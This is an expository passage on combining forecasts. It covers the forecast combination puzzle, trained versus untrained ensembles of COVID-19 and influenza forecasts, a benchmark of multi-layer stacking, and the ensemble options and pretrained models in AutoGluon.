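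Qian, Rolling and colleagues (2015), in *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attribute part of the puzzle to a confusion of aims. A forecaster may combine models to do as well as the best candidate without knowing which it is ("combining for adaptation"), or to beat all of them ("combining for improvement"). The second aim needs precise weights, so pursuing it introduces more estimation error. Using a method for one aim when the data suit the other can produce the puzzle. They propose including the simple average as a candidate in a method that weights candidates by past performance, which avoids most of the estimation error. One of them, Yuhong Yang, also co-developed the 2009 method for combining quantile estimators.

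If these explanations are right, the puzzle should weaken when many series share their weights. A 14-day window of the M4 daily data, with 4,227 series, holds about 59,000 outcomes. Even if strong correlation makes these worth only a few thousand independent ones, the error in estimating six shared weights adds almost nothing to the loss. The best weights may still change over time, and adding more series doesn't reduce that risk.

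### Trained and untrained epidemic forecasts

Epidemic forecasting provides the best-documented case of changing weights. From April 2020, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub combined many teams' quantile forecasts every week, for each state and up to four weeks ahead. *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Ray, Brooks and colleagues, 2022) compares "trained" ensembles, which use the teams' past scores, with "untrained" ones, which treat all teams equally.

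Their weights have a single parameter, however many teams take part. Let r_m be the weighted interval score of team m over recent weeks, relative to a baseline that projects the latest count forward. The weights are

w_m = exp(−θ r_m) / Σ_j exp(−θ r_j).

With θ = 0, all weights are equal. With θ = 5, a team with a relative score of 0.8 gets 7.4 times the weight of a team with a score of 1.2. Each week, Ray and colleagues chose the θ that would have given the lowest score over the training window. For the main test, which ran from May 2021 to March 2022, they decided beforehand to use the ten best teams and a 12-week window. They fitted the weights only to data available at the time, because health agencies revise their counts and training on the revised counts would have made the ensemble look better than it could have been.

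For deaths, the trained ensemble beat the equally weighted median in nearly every week. A few teams forecast deaths reliably well, partly because recent case counts help to predict deaths, and training gave those teams more weight. For cases, the trained ensembles did worse than the untrained ones. In July 2021 only one model predicted the rapid rise of the Delta wave, and it had by far the best score. A few weeks later, after its weight had increased, it was still predicting growth as the wave receded and had the worst score. Something similar happened with another model in the Omicron wave of January 2022. Over the whole test, both trained ensembles had mean scores for cases more than 2,000 points worse than the equally weighted median's.

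Ray and colleagues also tried separate weights for each horizon and quantile level, and found no strong or consistent gain. Weights that directly minimised the ensemble's own score performed about as well at best and were more sensitive to the choice of window and the number of teams.

Among the untrained ensembles, the median was usually better than the mean, often by a wide margin. If three teams forecast 80, 95 and 2,000 deaths, the mean is 725 and the median 95. Such outliers occurred, for example, after Ohio reported a large backlog of deaths in one week of February 2021 and some models projected the spike into the future.

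The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention later repeated the comparison for influenza in *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* (Frutos, Hines and colleagues, 2026). The study used the same kind of weights, capped at 0.3 per team, with training windows of two, four and six weeks. Over three seasons, at the national and state levels, 23 of the 36 trained ensembles scored better than the untrained median. The median trained on six weeks beat the untrained median at both levels in the first two seasons but at neither level in the third, which had several peaks.

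The difference between the national and state results fits the estimation-error explanation. At state level, where one set of weights is used for about fifty series, no trained ensemble was more than 4% worse than the untrained median. At national level, with a single series, the relative score ranged from 0.80 to 3.59. The worst values came from weighted means in the first season, which a few extreme forecasts could have caused. Frutos and colleagues still suggest using the untrained median until a trained method consistently does better.

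### Stacking in layers

Fitted weights have done better on larger collections of business, energy and transport data. *Multi-layer Stack Ensembles for Time Series Forecasting* compares 33 ways of combining forecasts on 50 datasets with about 90,000 series in total. The 11 candidate models include classical methods, neural networks, boosted trees and Chronos-Bolt, a model pretrained on a large collection of other series. Each combination trains on five backtest windows and forecasts a final one at nine quantile levels from 0.1 to 0.9.

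Eighteen of the methods are linear and differ mainly in how they share weights. They range from one weight per candidate to a separate weight for every candidate, series, step ahead and quantile level. The latter would require almost 58 million weights for the 32,436 monthly series of the M4 data. The table gives the best method of each type. The error is the scaled quantile loss relative to the simple median of the candidates, averaged over datasets, and the time is the median extra time to train the combination.

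| Method | Relative error | Average rank of 8 | Datasets won | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median of candidates | 1.000 | 5.92 | 3 | 1 s |
| Best single candidate on past windows | 1.001 | 5.43 | 9 | 2 s |
| Weights from past scores | 0.963 | 4.60 | 3 | 2 s |
| Greedy selection | 0.952 | 3.92 | 4 | 11 s |
| Linear weights | 0.947 | 3.62 | 3 | 11 s |
| Boosted trees as meta-learner | 1.011 | 5.43 | 4 | 27 s |
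| Best single combination | 0.973 | 4.27 | 1 | 484 s |
| Multi-layer stacking | 0.945 | 2.81 | 20 | 721 s |

The best linear method used one weight per candidate model and quantile level, shared across all series and forecast steps. For point forecasts, one weight per candidate was best. Sharing weights across series therefore worked best on average, but the best of the 18 variants was chosen using the test results, so the linear method's reported results are slightly optimistic.

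Multi-layer stacking avoids having to choose a combination method. The first layer contains the 11 candidates. The second contains 14 combination methods, including the median, greedy selection, several linear schemes and three nonlinear ones. These 14 methods train on the first four backtest windows and forecast the fifth. Greedy selection weights the 14 combinations by their pinball loss on the fifth window, and the 14 methods then retrain on all five windows before the final forecast. Skipping the retraining saves a third of the time and raises the relative error from 0.945 to 0.950.

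This method won on 20 of the 50 datasets, far more than any other, but its average error was only 0.2% lower than that of linear weights, and it adds about 65 times as much training time. On the 39 datasets where most of the second-layer methods were within 20% of the best, it usually came first or second. On the other 11, it tended to do worse than the rest, possibly because the last layer has only one window to learn from. Each dataset had only one run, so some of the wins may be luck.

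Fitted weights beat the median by about 5%, so the results do not show the forecast combination puzzle. The study attributes the difference from older research to the earlier work's use of small datasets, statistical models and point forecasts. The results agree with *The cost of ensembling* (Zanotti, 2025), which tested ten models and eight ensembles on two large retail datasets and found that the ensembles consistently improved accuracy, especially for probabilistic forecasts.

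### What AutoGluon does

AutoGluon now offers most of these methods. Its default, greedy selection, gives each candidate one weight for all series, steps ahead and quantile levels. AutoGluon's *Version 1.5.0*, the release notes for that version, list weights for individual series and multi-layer stacking among the additions. The documentation describes these alternatives:

- Per-series weights run greedy selection separately on each series. A series that was not in the training data gets the average weights of the others.
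- The median takes the middle value of the candidates' forecasts at each quantile level.
- Linear weights can vary by quantile level, by step ahead or by both, but not by series.
- Tabular stackers train a model such as boosted trees on the candidates' forecasts, either one model for all quantiles or one for each.

The rule that ignores models with more than ten times the median loss applies by default to all of these except the per-series weights. If five candidates have losses of 5, 6, 6, 7 and 80, the limit is 60 and the last candidate is ignored. A candidate with a loss of 50 would stay, so the rule removes only extremely poor models.

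According to its documentation, AutoGluon's *TimeSeriesPredictor.fit* uses one backtest window unless the user or a preset changes this. With only one window, per-series weights are risky. For the bakery chain, each shop's weights would be based on seven outcomes, of which fewer than one on average would be above the τ = 0.9 quantile. Several windows are worth the extra computation here. AutoGluon can also choose the number of windows based on the number and length of the series.

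With two layers of ensembles and the setting (3, 2), the first layer trains on the first three windows and the second on the last two. AutoGluon also computes all models' validation scores on those last two windows. The second layer's score is therefore too optimistic, for the same reason as with the weights in the rye bread example, and a fair comparison needs another window that no layer has used.

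### Libraries with pretrained models

Forecasting libraries increasingly include pretrained models like Chronos-Bolt, which can forecast a new series without any training on it. Backtests of these models take less compute because the models don't have to be retrained for each window. When the multi-layer study removed the five best candidates, including Chronos-Bolt, the error from picking a single candidate rose from 1.001 to 1.058 relative to the median. Linear weights had an error of 0.978 and multi-layer stacking 0.947. Picking a single candidate is therefore reasonable when a library has one strong pretrained model, but elaborate combinations help more when it doesn't.

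The newest evidence mostly comes from comparisons of whole systems. AutoGluon 1.5, which added the pretrained model Chronos-2 and the new ensembles, beat version 1.4 on up to 80% of the forecasting tasks used by AutoGluon's developers. Even when limited to ten minutes, it outperformed version 1.4 running for two hours. AutoGluon's *Version 1.6.0* adds another pretrained model, Toto 2.0, and its new presets beat version 1.5 on 65% of tasks. These win rates don't show how much of the improvement came from better candidate models and how much from better weighting, or how large the gains were.

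*Toto 2.0* (2026) includes an ensemble of only pretrained models, with weights that vary from one forecast window to the next. The ensemble follows FFORMA, an earlier method that learns from many series which weights suit a series with given features, such as a strong trend. All series share the rule that produces the weights, so the weights can still differ between series. Five of the ten models available to the ensemble are sizes of Toto 2.0 itself, so a plain average would give that family half the weight regardless of its accuracy.

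Pretrained candidates also bring a new kind of leakage. If a model was pretrained on the weeks used as backtest windows, its loss there is not held out, and its fitted weight will be too high. Some of the 50 datasets in the multi-layer study come from the paper that introduced the Chronos models, so overlap is possible there too. The safest test uses outcomes from after the model's release.
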